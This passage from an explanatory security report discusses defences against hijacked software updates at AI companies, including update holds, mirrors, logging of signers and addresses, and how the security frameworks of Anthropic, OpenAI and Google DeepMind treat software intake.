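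Delaying updates involves a similar trade-off. Holding each new release for a week would have kept out the malicious Claude Code extension, which Cursor's marketplace distributed for about eleven hours, but it would also have delayed security fixes by up to a week. A hold also does little against an attack that lasts for months. A sensible compromise is to let signed browser and operating-system updates through at once and hold packages and extensions, except for urgent fixes.

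The mirror becomes a valuable target because one mistake there affects everyone who uses it. The flaws that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory show that mirror software also needs to be patched quickly.

#### Logs that reveal a changed address or signer

For each update, a company can record the program that requested it, the domain and IP address, the server's certificate, and the file's hash and signer. A false DNS answer appears in these records as a familiar domain at an unfamiliar address. Large services change addresses often, so an alert works better if it is triggered by a change in the network that owns the address. A person still has to judge each alert, because a program's maker might legitimately move to the same cloud company that the attackers use.

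The file's signer changes less often. A company that recorded signers could have noticed WinGUp launching an installer without the usual Notepad++ signature. It would also have had a false alarm when the project switched to a GlobalSign certificate, but a quick check of the announcement would have resolved it.

Address records wouldn't have revealed the Virtualizor attack, because the address stayed the same. Madory advises companies to monitor routes and DNS for both their own services and the outside services they depend on. An AI developer could do this for the few suppliers whose updates run with administrator rights.

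None of these controls cover home computers. But the company can refuse work logins from devices it doesn't manage, which makes a password stolen from an employee's own computer much less useful. It can also shorten login sessions so that stolen cookies expire sooner, though employees then have to log in more often.

### What AI companies' security standards require

The leading AI companies' published standards cover software intake only in general terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, is the most specific. In the version in force in May 2025, the stricter ASL-3 security standard called for a software inventory, supply-chain security, software integrity checks and controls on which programs may run. When Anthropic put the standard into effect that month, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including one that limited staff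 computers to approved programs. Such a limit could stop a hijacked update from running even if the updater accepted it.

The same standard excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack. Some of the groups that hijack updates may be among them. The exclusion matters less here because these groups mostly exploit updaters that don't check signatures, and ordinary controls work against that whoever the attacker is.

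OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists secure development and the supply chain among the areas its security controls should cover. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets overall levels of protection for model weights, based on work by the research organisation RAND, and leaves the choice of controls open. None of the three documents specifies whether employees' laptops may run programs that update themselves, or who checks the signatures if they do.
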